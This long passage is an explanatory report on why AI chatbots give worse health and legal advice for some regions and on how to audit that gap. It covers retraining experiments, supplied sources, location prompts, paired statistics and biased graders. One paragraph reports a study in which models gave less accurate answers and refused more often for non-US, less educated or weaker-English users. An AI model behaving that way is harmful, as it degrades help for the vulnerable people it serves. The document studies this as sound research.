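The comparison is hardest to make for people with no health professional to consult. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time might help a parent whose only other source of advice is a neighbour, or it might persuade that parent to delay a long but necessary journey to hospital. The Kenyan trial can't distinguish these outcomes, because everyone in it had already reached a clinic. To do so, a trial would have to offer a chatbot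 to some households far from care and follow the health of every household in the trial, including those that never used the chatbot.

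## Experiments that change the data, the stated location or the sources

In a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. There is much less text about Ethiopia than about the United States, but Ethiopia is also poorer, and most people there speak languages with little text online. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. To separate their effects, researchers have changed the training text, the location a model receives or the sources it can read, one at a time.

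### Other explanations for a regional gap

| Explanation | How it could produce a gap | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| National wealth | Richer countries publish better statistics and clearer rules | Compare places with similar wealth but different amounts of text |
| Language | The model understands or writes the user's language poorly | Ask about the same place in two languages |
| Missing guidelines | The country has no agreed answer for a model to learn | Use only questions that a written local rule settles |
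| Post-training | Raters from a few countries prefer answers that suit their own | Compare a model before and after post-training |
| Product settings | The app gives the model no location, or the wrong one | Change only the location that the app passes on |
| Harder questions | Questions about one region are more obscure or complicated | Have people answer them with the sources in front of them |

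Language alone can have a large effect on safety. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared clinical answers in English and in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. Models small enough to run on local computers gave harmful answers in 5% of the English cases and 38% of the Hausa ones. The leading model in the test gave no harmful answers in either language. The small models answered competently in English, so their failures in Hausa don't show a lack of medical knowledge.

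*CUS-QA* (2025) tested models' regional knowledge of Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and the models sometimes did better in English than in the language of the country.

Wealth is harder to separate from coverage because it probably affects how much text there is. Rich countries have more newspapers, universities and government websites, so the link between GDP and recall of news events fits both explanations. Comparing regions within one country helps only partly. *CARTE* (2026) found that three families of models knew the Paris region better than France's other regions. *CARTE* attributes this to the training text, but the Paris region is also the richest in France.

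### Removing text and retraining a model

An older experiment with trivia questions provides the clearest evidence that models lack knowledge because their training data lacks the relevant text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

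To check whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves, the researchers also measured how accurately people answered questions when given the background text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. This suggests the questions about rare facts were not harder to understand, though they could still be harder to answer from memory.

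To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the collection of English web pages.
2. They grouped trivia questions by the number of relevant documents, chose 100 from each group, and deleted every relevant document. This removed about 30% of C4.
3. They trained a new model on the remaining text and compared the two models' answers to the chosen questions.

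The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, the two models scored about the same, because even the original model rarely answered correctly. The new model also had less training overall, but this made it only slightly worse in general and is unlikely to explain the large drop.

A model presumably learns a Malawian tenancy rule the same way it learns Dante's birthplace, but nobody has tested this by removing a country's laws from the training data. The models tested are also old, and newer ones recall far more.

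The experiment shows a weakness in measuring coverage by how often a country appears in training data. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject no longer predicted accuracy. A model trained on many pages about Malawi may therefore have learned nothing about eviction there.

Adding general web text may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections, including C4, The Pile and Wikipedia, and found that they covered mostly the same facts well. The rank correlations between their counts of relevant documents ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A developer who wants to fill a regional gap probably has to look for text specifically about that region.

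### Leaving out a continent

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, addressed the regional question more directly. They trained small models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, and left one continent out of some models' training. Whichever continent they left out, those models were worse at predicting its news.

Leaving out American news did the least damage, apparently because news from the other continents covered similar ground. African news shared relatively few names of people, places and organisations with news from other continents, so text from elsewhere may be a poor substitute for it. However, predicting a news article is very different from giving advice. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences between continents could be due to chance.

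The same study tested whether labels help a model keep different countries' facts apart. In some versions, the researchers put the web address, country and continent above each article during training. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which department publishes the census. They asked each question about two countries, and a model succeeded only if it favoured the right answer for both.

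When the prompt named the country, training with labels raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on the pairs from 21.4% to 24.1%. The labels didn't make up for a continent missing from the training data. Most of their benefit came from the web address, which developers lose if they keep only an article's text.

### Adding local health and legal text

The most relevant health experiment comes from HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots on maternal health and vaccination. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, extra training on questions and answers written for Nigeria, with separate versions for maternal health and vaccination. Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers to 100 questions per subject without knowing which model produced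 them.

| Doctors' assessment | Maternal health: original | Maternal health: retrained | Vaccination: original | Vaccination: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Suitability for Africa (out of 5) | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Serious problems flagged | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |
| Safety problems among these | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

The extra training improved the advice on maternal health but made the advice on vaccination worse. Most of the safety problems in the retrained vaccination model's answers concerned keeping vaccines cold, and a doctor noted that its advice on power cuts was poor.

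Clinicians prepared about 32% of the maternal-health material but none of the vaccination material, about 89% of which GPT-4o generated from web pages. Ajibade and colleagues suspect that this difference in quality explains the results, though the vaccination set was also a quarter of the size.

Even the improvement in maternal health doesn't show that the content helped because it was Nigerian. The ratings rose by 0.21 for medical accuracy and 0.15 for suitability, but good maternal-health material from anywhere might have raised them as much. To find out, the researchers would need a third version trained on the same amount of American or British material. Both doctors worked for HelpMum, although they didn't know which answers came from its models.

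The evidence on law is weaker than it looks. In *Juru*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2024) gave a Portuguese-language model extra training on Brazilian legal text, most of it academic papers. Its average score on two sets of law exam questions rose from 65.2% to 72.0%. But that average weights a set of 160 questions and a set of 35 equally, and the improvement amounts to only about eight more correct answers.

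The researchers also chose the stage of training with the best results on these exams, which makes the gain look larger. The exams were already public when the researchers collected the training text, so the text may have contained some of the answers. On another set of exams, the model got worse in 48 of 53 subject areas. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), legal training raised two models' accuracy on legal questions but made them more likely to answer confidently when the supplied documents lacked the necessary evidence.

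The benefit of training a model on local text may depend on the language people use to ask questions. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) compared a Llama model before and after extra training on Swedish text. On questions in Swedish, the retrained model gained 134 correct answers and lost 92. On the English versions, it gained 92 and lost 190. The same training could therefore improve answers for a Swedish speaker in Stockholm and worsen them for an immigrant there who asks in English.

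The type of training text matters as well as the amount. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) adapted a model to Québec French, and the model scored 33.7% on a test of regional expressions. Removing the literary works from its training text lowered the score to 28.3%, but removing Wikipedia, which was twice as large, made no difference. Statutes and clinical guidelines may also matter more than their share of the text suggests.

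### Telling the model where the user is

A model often needs the user's location to choose the right rule, but naming a place can also add stereotypes and irrelevant details to the answer. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Col and Chan gave five models 100 requests unrelated to location, such as writing a metaphor about time. They repeated each request for users in 193 countries and checked whether the answer mentioned the user's country or places in it.

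When no location was given, Llama 3.1 8B made such references in 0.04% of its answers. The rate rose to 31.7% when both the system instructions and a user profile named the country. Another model, Qwen3 8B, compared time to a tide in Kiribati when the profile placed the user there. Even the word "Unknown" in place of a country raised Llama's rate to as much as 2.9%, and some answers treated Unknown as a real place.

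Where a product states the user's country also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made local references in 3.8% of answers when the country was in the system instructions and in 16.0% when it was in the user profile. One app could therefore adapt its answers to a user's country much more than another app built on the same model.

Col and Chan did not measure accuracy, and a metaphor about a tide is harmless. In health advice, though, the same tendency to refer to the stated location might lead a model to suggest a tropical disease to someone in Kampala who has an ordinary cold. Col and Chan found no significant link between these references and a country's GDP or internet use, so the effect doesn't simply follow wealth. Their prompts didn't say when to use the location. A developer could add that instruction, but it might not always work.

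*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude Opus, all since replaced by newer models, gave less accurate answers and refused more often when the user came from outside the United States, had less education or spoke English less well. This suggests that a model can give some users a worse answer even when it is capable of a better one.

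*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (January 2026) tested whether models choose between places without a good reason. It gave ten models 100 forced choices, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK, with no other information about either. The score was the share of prompts on which the model picked a side, multiplied by ten. In tests from July to September 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5.

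This score measures how often a model made a choice, not which region it preferred. A model that picked India half the time and the UK the other half would score 10. Many of the prompts required a one-word answer, which encouraged a choice. The models probably learned from much of the same web text, so post-training could explain why some declined to choose much more often than others, but the study did not test this.

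### Giving the model a source

Giving a model the relevant facts shows whether it failed because it lacked information or for another reason. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 600 statements from the news, 100 from each of six regions. Half of the statements were true. The models answered "true", "false" or "unclear", first with no help, then with access to Wikipedia, and then with the fact check or news article each statement came from. The tests ran from October 2024 to January 2025.

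In the table, the Global North means North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and the Global South means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

| Model | Help | Correct: Global North | Correct: Global South | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19 |
| GPT-4o | Source article | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14 |
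| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Source article | 99.0% | 98.3% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 | None | 89.0% | 75.3% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 | Wikipedia | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 | Source article | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1 |

Supplying the source article nearly closed the gap for every model. The models could therefore understand statements from all six regions, and their earlier failures were most likely due to missing information. But these articles usually state the answer directly. A statute or clinical guideline takes more interpretation, which may be one reason why supplying guidelines closed only about half of the gap in the Gemini experiment.

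Access to Wikipedia didn't help, and it widened the gap for Claude and Llama. The models had to look up articles by name, and few local rumours have an article. Wikipedia's thin coverage of Africa probably made this worse.

The scores with Wikipedia were low largely because Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as incorrect. GPT-4o answered "unclear" 184 times without help and 396 times with Wikipedia. It labelled only seven of the 600 statements true when they were false or false when they were true, so "unclear" answers made up almost all of its regional gap. An "unclear" answer is less useful than a correct one to someone checking a rumour about a medicine, but it is much safer than a wrong one.

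Search can also fail within a rich, English-speaking country. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from census data, local news and local Reddit forums. The best model answered only 56.8% of the non-numerical questions correctly.

The paper reports that web search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points, but this figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 4.3 points, from 52.5% to 56.8%. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell 11.4 points with search, from 47.0% to 35.6%. GPT-4.1 left 7.1% of the questions unanswered with search and none without it, but this can't account for the whole drop.

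On numerical questions, by contrast, search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 6.2% to 15.5%. Official statistics may be easier to find online than the details of a county dispute.

### Why search inherits the web's imbalance

Much local information never reaches a search engine. Gao and colleagues point out that search engines rarely fully index sources such as county newsletters and local forums. A clinic's opening hours may appear only on a notice at its door or in a WhatsApp group.

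The search engine also has to rank the right page near the top. A simple search program that Kandpal and colleagues tested on Wikipedia was somewhat worse at finding passages about facts that appear in few documents. Search still helped most with rare facts, because the models were so inaccurate on them without it.

Search programs can work less well in African languages than in English. *AfrIFact* (2026) scored how well they ranked relevant health documents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One widely used program scored 0.524 in English and an average of 0.366 in African languages. A nurse who searches in Hausa may miss a guideline that the same program would find in English.

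American pages can also displace the local ones. In the *WildSEEK* test, answers defaulted to American rules or norms slightly more often with search than without it.

Search therefore works best for places that already have good local pages. It can narrow a regional gap, as it did for the international patients in the Gemini experiment, but it may widen the gap for a country whose rules are not online. Giving the model the right document avoids this problem, but someone has to find or write the document and keep it up to date.

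### Which links have causal evidence

| Link | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less text about a fact leads to worse recall | Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents and retrained a model | Causal, for trivia |
| Less text from a region makes a model worse at predicting its text | Mukherjee and colleagues left out whole continents | Causal, for English news |
| Missing local information leads to worse answers | Coelho and colleagues supplied the source article, and other researchers supplied medical guidelines | Causal, for fact-checking and guideline adherence |
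| Less training text about a region leads to worse health or legal advice there | Models do worse on some regions with less text | Correlation |
| Worse advice in a region leads to more harm there | No study compares harm between regions | No direct evidence |

The causal results make it likely that thin coverage worsens some advice, but they don't show by how much. Their effects can't be added together because each experiment used different models and a different task. If supplying a document improves an answer, that shows the model needed the information, but not whether the training text lacked it or the model failed to recall it.

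A more direct experiment would be to pretrain two models on data that differs only in how much health and legal text it includes about one country, then give both the same post-training. Local experts would grade the models' advice for that country and for another. Researchers could start by removing text about a well-covered country such as Australia, which would be easier than finding enough new text about Malawi. The experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to give useful advice.

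## How to measure a regional gap in safety advice

A fair test of the regional gap would give an AI the same practical problems set in different places, grade each answer by local rules, and include enough problems to rule out chance. The paired experiments in medicine and law come closest to this, but they mostly compared rich places with plenty of text. A similar audit could include Malawi or Bolivia.

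### The steps of an audit

1. Choose regions that differ in coverage and population, including some with similar incomes but different amounts of text.
2. Write practical problems with doctors, lawyers or emergency workers from each region, and set every problem in every region.
3. Record the correct answer for each region, its source and the date on which it applied.
4. Put each problem to the chatbot several times per region, changing only the name of the place.
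5. Have local experts grade the answers by how much damage each mistake could do.
6. Compare the regions problem by problem.

The source of the problems matters because people ask about what goes wrong in their own country. The legal problems that Curran and colleagues used came from a mostly American forum, which may have favoured Los Angeles. An audit can avoid this by collecting an equal share of the problems in each region and adapting each one to the other regions.

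Two African projects show how to collect local clinical questions. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) gathered 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) drew 507 cases from a pool of 5,107 Kenyan scenarios for *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Panels of physicians rated answers from five models and from Kenyan clinicians without knowing who had written them. Neither project posed the same problems for a second country, so neither can measure a regional gap, but their questions could supply the African part of a matched test.

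Some safety problems don't apply in every region. A question about a cobra bite makes little sense in Norway, so a matched test has to leave it out. Local knowledge often matters most for such questions, so each region also needs a separate score for its unmatched problems.

The date of each guideline matters because models often give outdated advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 cases based on recent revisions to American guidance. The seven models they tested followed the new advice 70.9% of the time on average, and 15 percentage points more often when given the revised text. If one country rewrote its guidelines last year and another in 2015, a difference between their scores may be due mostly to the age of the guidelines, not the amount of training data.

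The same researchers gave the top grade to advice that matched the guidance or was an equally good alternative. A minor deviation is safe but not ideal, such as ordering a test too early. A moderate deviation leaves out something important without an immediate risk of severe harm. A major deviation recommends a dangerous drug or an unsafe dose, or misses an emergency. With small changes, this scale would also suit law, where the lowest grade could go to a wrong deadline that makes someone miss the chance to appeal.

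### Separating place from language

A two-by-two design separates the effect of place from the effect of language by asking about two places in two languages.

*NaijaFacts* (2026) measured a regional gap in factual knowledge. It put the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States to eight models in several languages. In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the British and American ones.

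From these figures, the Nigerian deficit in Yoruba works out to only about 15 to 17 points. It shrank because the models did much worse on Britain and the United States in Yoruba, so the smaller gap does not mean better advice for Nigerians. The paper's explanation is that using Yoruba lowers scores more where the models have more knowledge to lose. A study that compared only American questions in English with Nigerian questions in Yoruba would have found a gap of about 39 points, but could not have shown how much of it was due to place and how much to language.

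An audit should report all four scores because the effect of language depends on the country. A single "language effect" averaged over both countries would be too large for Nigeria and too small for the United States.

### Leaving the location out

To test which place a model assumes by default, the auditor adds a version of each problem that names no location and records which country's rules the answer uses. These answers can't be graded as right or wrong, because the auditor can't judge an answer based on Californian law, for example, without knowing where the user lives.

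Wang and Suresh sorted such answers by whether they assumed one country, compared several, stayed general or did not address the question. They used human coders because a model grading the answers might make the same assumptions as the model that wrote them. A second coder independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3%.

A question's wording can reveal the user's country, so the auditor has to remove such clues. Ceron and colleagues took mentions of Medicare or a W-2 tax form as signs of an American user, and mentions of the NHS or Universal Credit as signs of a British one. When a question had no such clue, they marked down answers that treated American agencies or laws as the norm, unless the answer clearly said that it applied to the United States or told the user to check local rules. That exception is sensible, because a user in Lagos who reads "under US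 law" knows to ask again about Nigerian law.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit poses 400 matched problems for region A, which has a great deal of text, and region B, which has little. The results, which are invented, are as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 280 | 60 |
| A wrong | 24 | 36 |

The chatbot is right on 340 of the 400 problems for A (85%) and 304 for B (76%), so the regional gap is 9 percentage points. The auditor then calculates a margin of error to find out how far chance could have moved that figure. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary from one set of problems to another.

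A paired analysis uses the fact that both regions had the same problems. The 280 that the chatbot got right for both and the 36 that it got wrong for both don't favour either region, so the gap depends on the other 84:

paired margin = 1.96 × √(60 + 24 − (60 − 24)²/400) / 400 = 0.044, or 4.4 points

An unpaired analysis ignores the matching and treats the results as two separate samples:

unpaired margin = 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/400 + 0.76 × 0.24/400) = 0.055, or 5.5 points

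Both analyses rule out a gap of zero here, but a smaller audit might need the paired one. With 130 problems in the same proportions, the margin of error would be 7.7 points with pairing and 9.6 without, so only the paired analysis would show that the 9-point gap was unlikely to be chance.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the two regions' results agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend pairing when comparing two models on the same questions. The second paper reports that careful paired analysis can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Pairing will probably help less when one model answers for two places, because knowing California's deadline for returning a deposit doesn't help the model give the one in New South Wales.

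### How many problems are enough?

Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time in one region and 75% in another. An auditor who uses separate questions for each region, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, needs the following number per region:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 247

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. So the auditor needs about 250 questions per region. If the problems are matched and the two regions' results differ about as often as in the worked example, about 160 are enough.

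Many published tests are much smaller. With 30 separate vignettes per region, a study would detect the fall from 85% to 75% only about one time in six. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the second region scored about 54% or lower. Finding no significant gap in a study this small is therefore very weak evidence that the regions get equally good advice.

A model that doesn't know a rule will probably fail all ten versions of a question about it, so rewording the question doesn't solve the problem. Miller recommends standard errors that account for related questions. In Wang and Suresh's study, the four American models, given no added instruction, assumed Chinese rules 42.5 points more often for Chinese prompts than for English ones. If the 240 answers in each language were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points. Wang and Suresh instead resampled whole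 models and whole prompts, which gave a range from 17 to 65 points.

Errors in this calculation are apparently common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the worked example, its correct paired margin would be between 7.3 and 11 points, and the 9-point gap might be due to chance.

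### What each measure hides

A single number can't describe how a chatbot treats 200 countries. The most useful measures each leave something out:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Regional gap | A's accuracy minus B's | Whether both regions get bad advice |
| Error ratio | B's error rate divided by A's | Whether errors are common or rare |
| Worst region's score | The lowest accuracy of any region | How the other regions do, and how much bad luck lowered the score |
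| Severe-error rate | Share of answers that could cause serious harm | Frequent smaller mistakes |
| Population-weighted harm | Users × error rate × average harm per error, added up over regions | Very bad advice in small countries |
| Slope on coverage | Change in the error rate for each tenfold increase in text | Countries that don't fit the trend |

In the worked example, the error rates are 15% and 24%, so the error ratio is 1.6. A chatbot with error rates of 1% and 1.6% would have the same ratio, though its gap would be only 0.6 points.

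The worst region's score is useful because a developer can't raise it by improving advice for Americans. But it exaggerates the problem when an audit covers many regions with few questions each. If a chatbot were right 80% of the time in all of 20 regions, and each region had 100 questions, the lowest score would typically be about 72% or 73% by chance. The auditor can check whether a low score is due to chance by retesting that region with new questions.

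Severe errors matter most and are the hardest to count. Suppose six of the chatbot's 400 answers in each region of the worked example contain a severe error. The severe-error rate is 1.5% in both regions, so the whole 9-point gap comes from milder errors. Even an audit that finds no severe errors in 400 answers can't rule out a rate of about 0.75%, which would mean about 7,500 severe errors in every million answers.

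Population-weighted harm comes closest to what a government would want to know, but it requires numbers that nobody has, such as how often people act on a wrong answer. It also lets large countries dominate, as the United States dominates the overall score in ListQA. If countries are weighted by number of users instead, a country where people give up on a chatbot because its advice is poor counts for less, and the total improves.

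The slope tests whether advice gets worse as coverage falls:

error rate = a + b × log₁₀(coverage)

If b is −4 points, the error rate is 4 points lower for each tenfold increase in text, so a country with 1,000 times as much text as another has a rate 12 points lower. The logarithm makes sense because a model probably learns more from the first hundred pages about a country's law than from another hundred added to a million. In the trivia test by Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in the number of relevant documents.

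A steep slope doesn't prove that coverage causes the gap, because richer countries have more text and the slope could reflect their wealth instead. The result also depends on how the auditor counts coverage. The United States would rank very high if the auditor counted text by server location, but very low if the auditor counted it by country domain.

### Scores for clusters of errors on a map

Geographers have developed measures that don't require the auditor to divide the world into regions first. They test whether a model's wrong answers cluster on a map more than chance would predict. *TorchSpatial* (2024) warns that results from the classic statistics for this, such as Moran's I, can't be compared between models, and proposes two scores that should be comparable. *GeoBS* (2025) extends the set to five and provides free software to calculate them.

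The scores can still be misleading. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) points out that a model that is wrong almost everywhere gets a high score on one of them, no matter where its few right answers fall. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the right and wrong marks at random among the locations, recalculating the score, and subtracting the new score from the original. The difference is the part of the score that depends on where the errors are.

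These measures work better for facts that vary gradually with distance, such as climate or the range of a snake, than for law. Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany face each other across the Rhine, so a map-based score treats them as neighbours, even though different rules apply to their tenants. A chatbot that gave equally bad advice everywhere would also score well, because its errors would not cluster.

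### Answers that are hard to grade

Some problems have no written local rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how human experts and language models can differ in such cases. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. They agreed closely where the marking rules were explicit. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, while 22 of the models graded at or near the majority reading and none reproduced the minority one.

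If an audit used a model to settle questions on which local experts disagree, it would count only one answer as correct. A better audit would accept any answer that a qualified local expert would defend, and report the results for these questions separately. Dropping the questions would make the comparison cleaner, but it would remove more questions from countries with few written guidelines than from others, and users in those countries may have the most trouble getting good advice.

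Other answers are medically correct but useless where the patient lives. Korom and colleagues used a form to instruct the physicians who reviewed Kenyan clinic records to consider local practice, common diseases and available resources, and to expect shorter notes from clinical officers than from physicians. This is fair to the officers, but under a similar rule a chatbot that never mentioned scans to Kenyans could get full marks, even when a patient could have travelled to get one. Graders can avoid this by scoring separately whether the advice is medically or legally right and whether the person can follow it.

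Refusals can also distort the comparison. Dey and colleagues (*Beyond the Rubric*, 2025) tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for women in Mumbai. It could not answer 86 of 330 questions, in some cases because they named places outside its material, such as Egypt or Johannesburg. The researchers scored only the other 244. That was reasonable for a service designed for Mumbai, but a general chatbot scored this way would appear to serve Egyptians better than it does if it declined the hardest questions about Egypt.

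Refusals also lower the bias score used by Manvi and colleagues, which makes sense when the question is how attractive a town's residents are. For safety advice, a refusal is usually safer than a wrong dose, but it doesn't help someone who has nobody else to ask, so the audit should report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Graders with a regional bias

Models are much cheaper graders than experts. At the prices Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) paid in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, GPT-6.1 could grade 4,000 answers for $3 to $20, depending on their length. But a grader that is less accurate for one region can create a false gap or hide a real one.

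Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time in both Los Angeles and Lagos. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers for Los Angeles and 12% of those for Lagos, the reported scores are 78.4% and 70.4%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from grading errors.

The Mumbai test contains errors of this kind. Dey and colleagues used HealthBench's written criteria and automatic grader. When someone asked what an IUD (a contraceptive coil) costs, the chatbot said that Indian government hospitals fit them for free and that a copper one costs about 150 to 300 rupees at a pharmacy. The grader marked this answer down because the criterion required American insurance rules and a price in dollars.

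Some of the low marks were fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and could not sleep. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation and told her to consult a doctor. The criterion required the names of antidepressants, which the researchers reasonably considered unsuitable for this service. But a strict Indian doctor might also have wanted a more urgent referral. Dey and colleagues describe examples but don't count how many marks the chatbot lost unfairly, so the size of the bias is unknown.

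Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how well HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and their marking criteria suit Japan. It rated 82.1% of the conversations as directly applicable, but only 39.1% of the criteria. The criteria counts add up to 5,000, although HealthBench has nearly ten times as many criteria, so the model apparently gave one label to each conversation's whole set. If so, a single American detail could have caused a whole set of ten criteria to be labelled as needing changes. The researchers don't report having Japanese doctors check the labels.

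Automatic graders can also be too lenient. Liu and colleagues asked three models whether answers to multiple-choice questions were right, using the same questions in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. Jev, a cheaper model that outputs only probabilities, averaged 93.4% and fell to 77.5% in Yoruba. Half of the answers were wrong, so the paper's figures imply that in languages with little text, Jev accepted about one in six of the wrong answers after rejecting them in English, compared with about one in 50 for GPT-6.1. Suppose 85% of answers are right in English and 75% are right in a language with little text. A grader as lenient as Jev in the second language, with no other errors, would measure a gap of about 6 points instead of 10.

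That experiment concerns language, and there is little evidence on how accurately graders judge advice for different regions when the language is the same. The 89% agreement between Bergamaschi and colleagues' grader and physicians comes from American cases, and physicians rated only one of those 200 plans a major deviation, so it is almost no evidence of whether the grader would notice dangerous advice, in the United States or elsewhere.

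High agreement can also be misleading when most answers get the same grade. If two graders each label 95% of answers "safe" at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this problem in practice and recommends measures such as Cohen's κ, which subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

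The two random graders have a κ of zero. The lawyers in the three-city legal study reached 0.66 on the answers they both graded, which is good agreement, though they still differed on some.

Researchers often skip such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as graders in several languages or in languages with little text. Most used a single grading model, and the review found that researchers tended to trust its verdicts too much.

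An auditor can correct for a biased grader by having local experts regrade a random sample from each region without seeing the first grade. This gives s, the share of correct answers that the automatic grader accepts, and f, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

true accuracy = (share of answers accepted − f) / (s − f)

In the Lagos example, s is 0.88 and f is zero, so the reported 70.4% becomes 80%. Estimating a rejection rate of about 10% to within 5 points takes around 140 correct answers per region. Experts should regrade every answer the model marks as severely wrong, since there will be few of them.

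Grading by exact match to an answer key is no safer than grading with a model. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to a reading test called DROP and rewrote them with another valid spelling, date format or time format. The test's exact-match scorer accepted only a third of the rewritten answers, though the sample was small. A grader that rejects "19:00" because the answer key has "7 pm" would penalise correct answers written in a format that much of the world uses.

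### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can do much of this work, since anyone can put questions to a public chatbot. They can't find out how much text about Malawi a model was trained on or how many Malawians use it. To let others check for a regional gap and its causes, a developer would have to publish:

- accuracy, severe errors and refusals by country, with the number of questions, the test date and the exact model and product
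- how the graders were chosen, and how accurate they were for each region
- the share of training text from or about each country, how the developer determined the place, and how much of it is official health or legal material
- which products use the location of the person asking, and what they do when it is missing
- the approximate number of health and legal questions from each country

A developer can do all of this without revealing its sources page by page. Publishing every test question would let future models train on the answers, so the developer could release a sample and give the rest to an independent auditor.

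It is unclear whether any 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) includes such results by country. The regional test by Bergamaschi and colleagues is a partial example, because Google employees ran it on Google's own models and published the gap. But it combines several countries under "international", and the researchers can't release the cases because the cases are based on licensed text.

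The tests also need better documentation. Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 16 widely used test sets and image collections. All 16 gave traceable information about where the content came from and mentioned an intended use, but none specified in a form that others could check which people or settings the scores were meant to represent. A developer can therefore report a high score on a medical test without anyone being able to tell whether it applies to patients in Kenya.

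Critics in underrepresented regions may lack the means to run their own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenyan authors who criticised HealthBench for relying on expert opinion, neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western medical practice. They proposed a replacement based on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines. They worked only from public documents, without access to models or computing power, and did not run the test.
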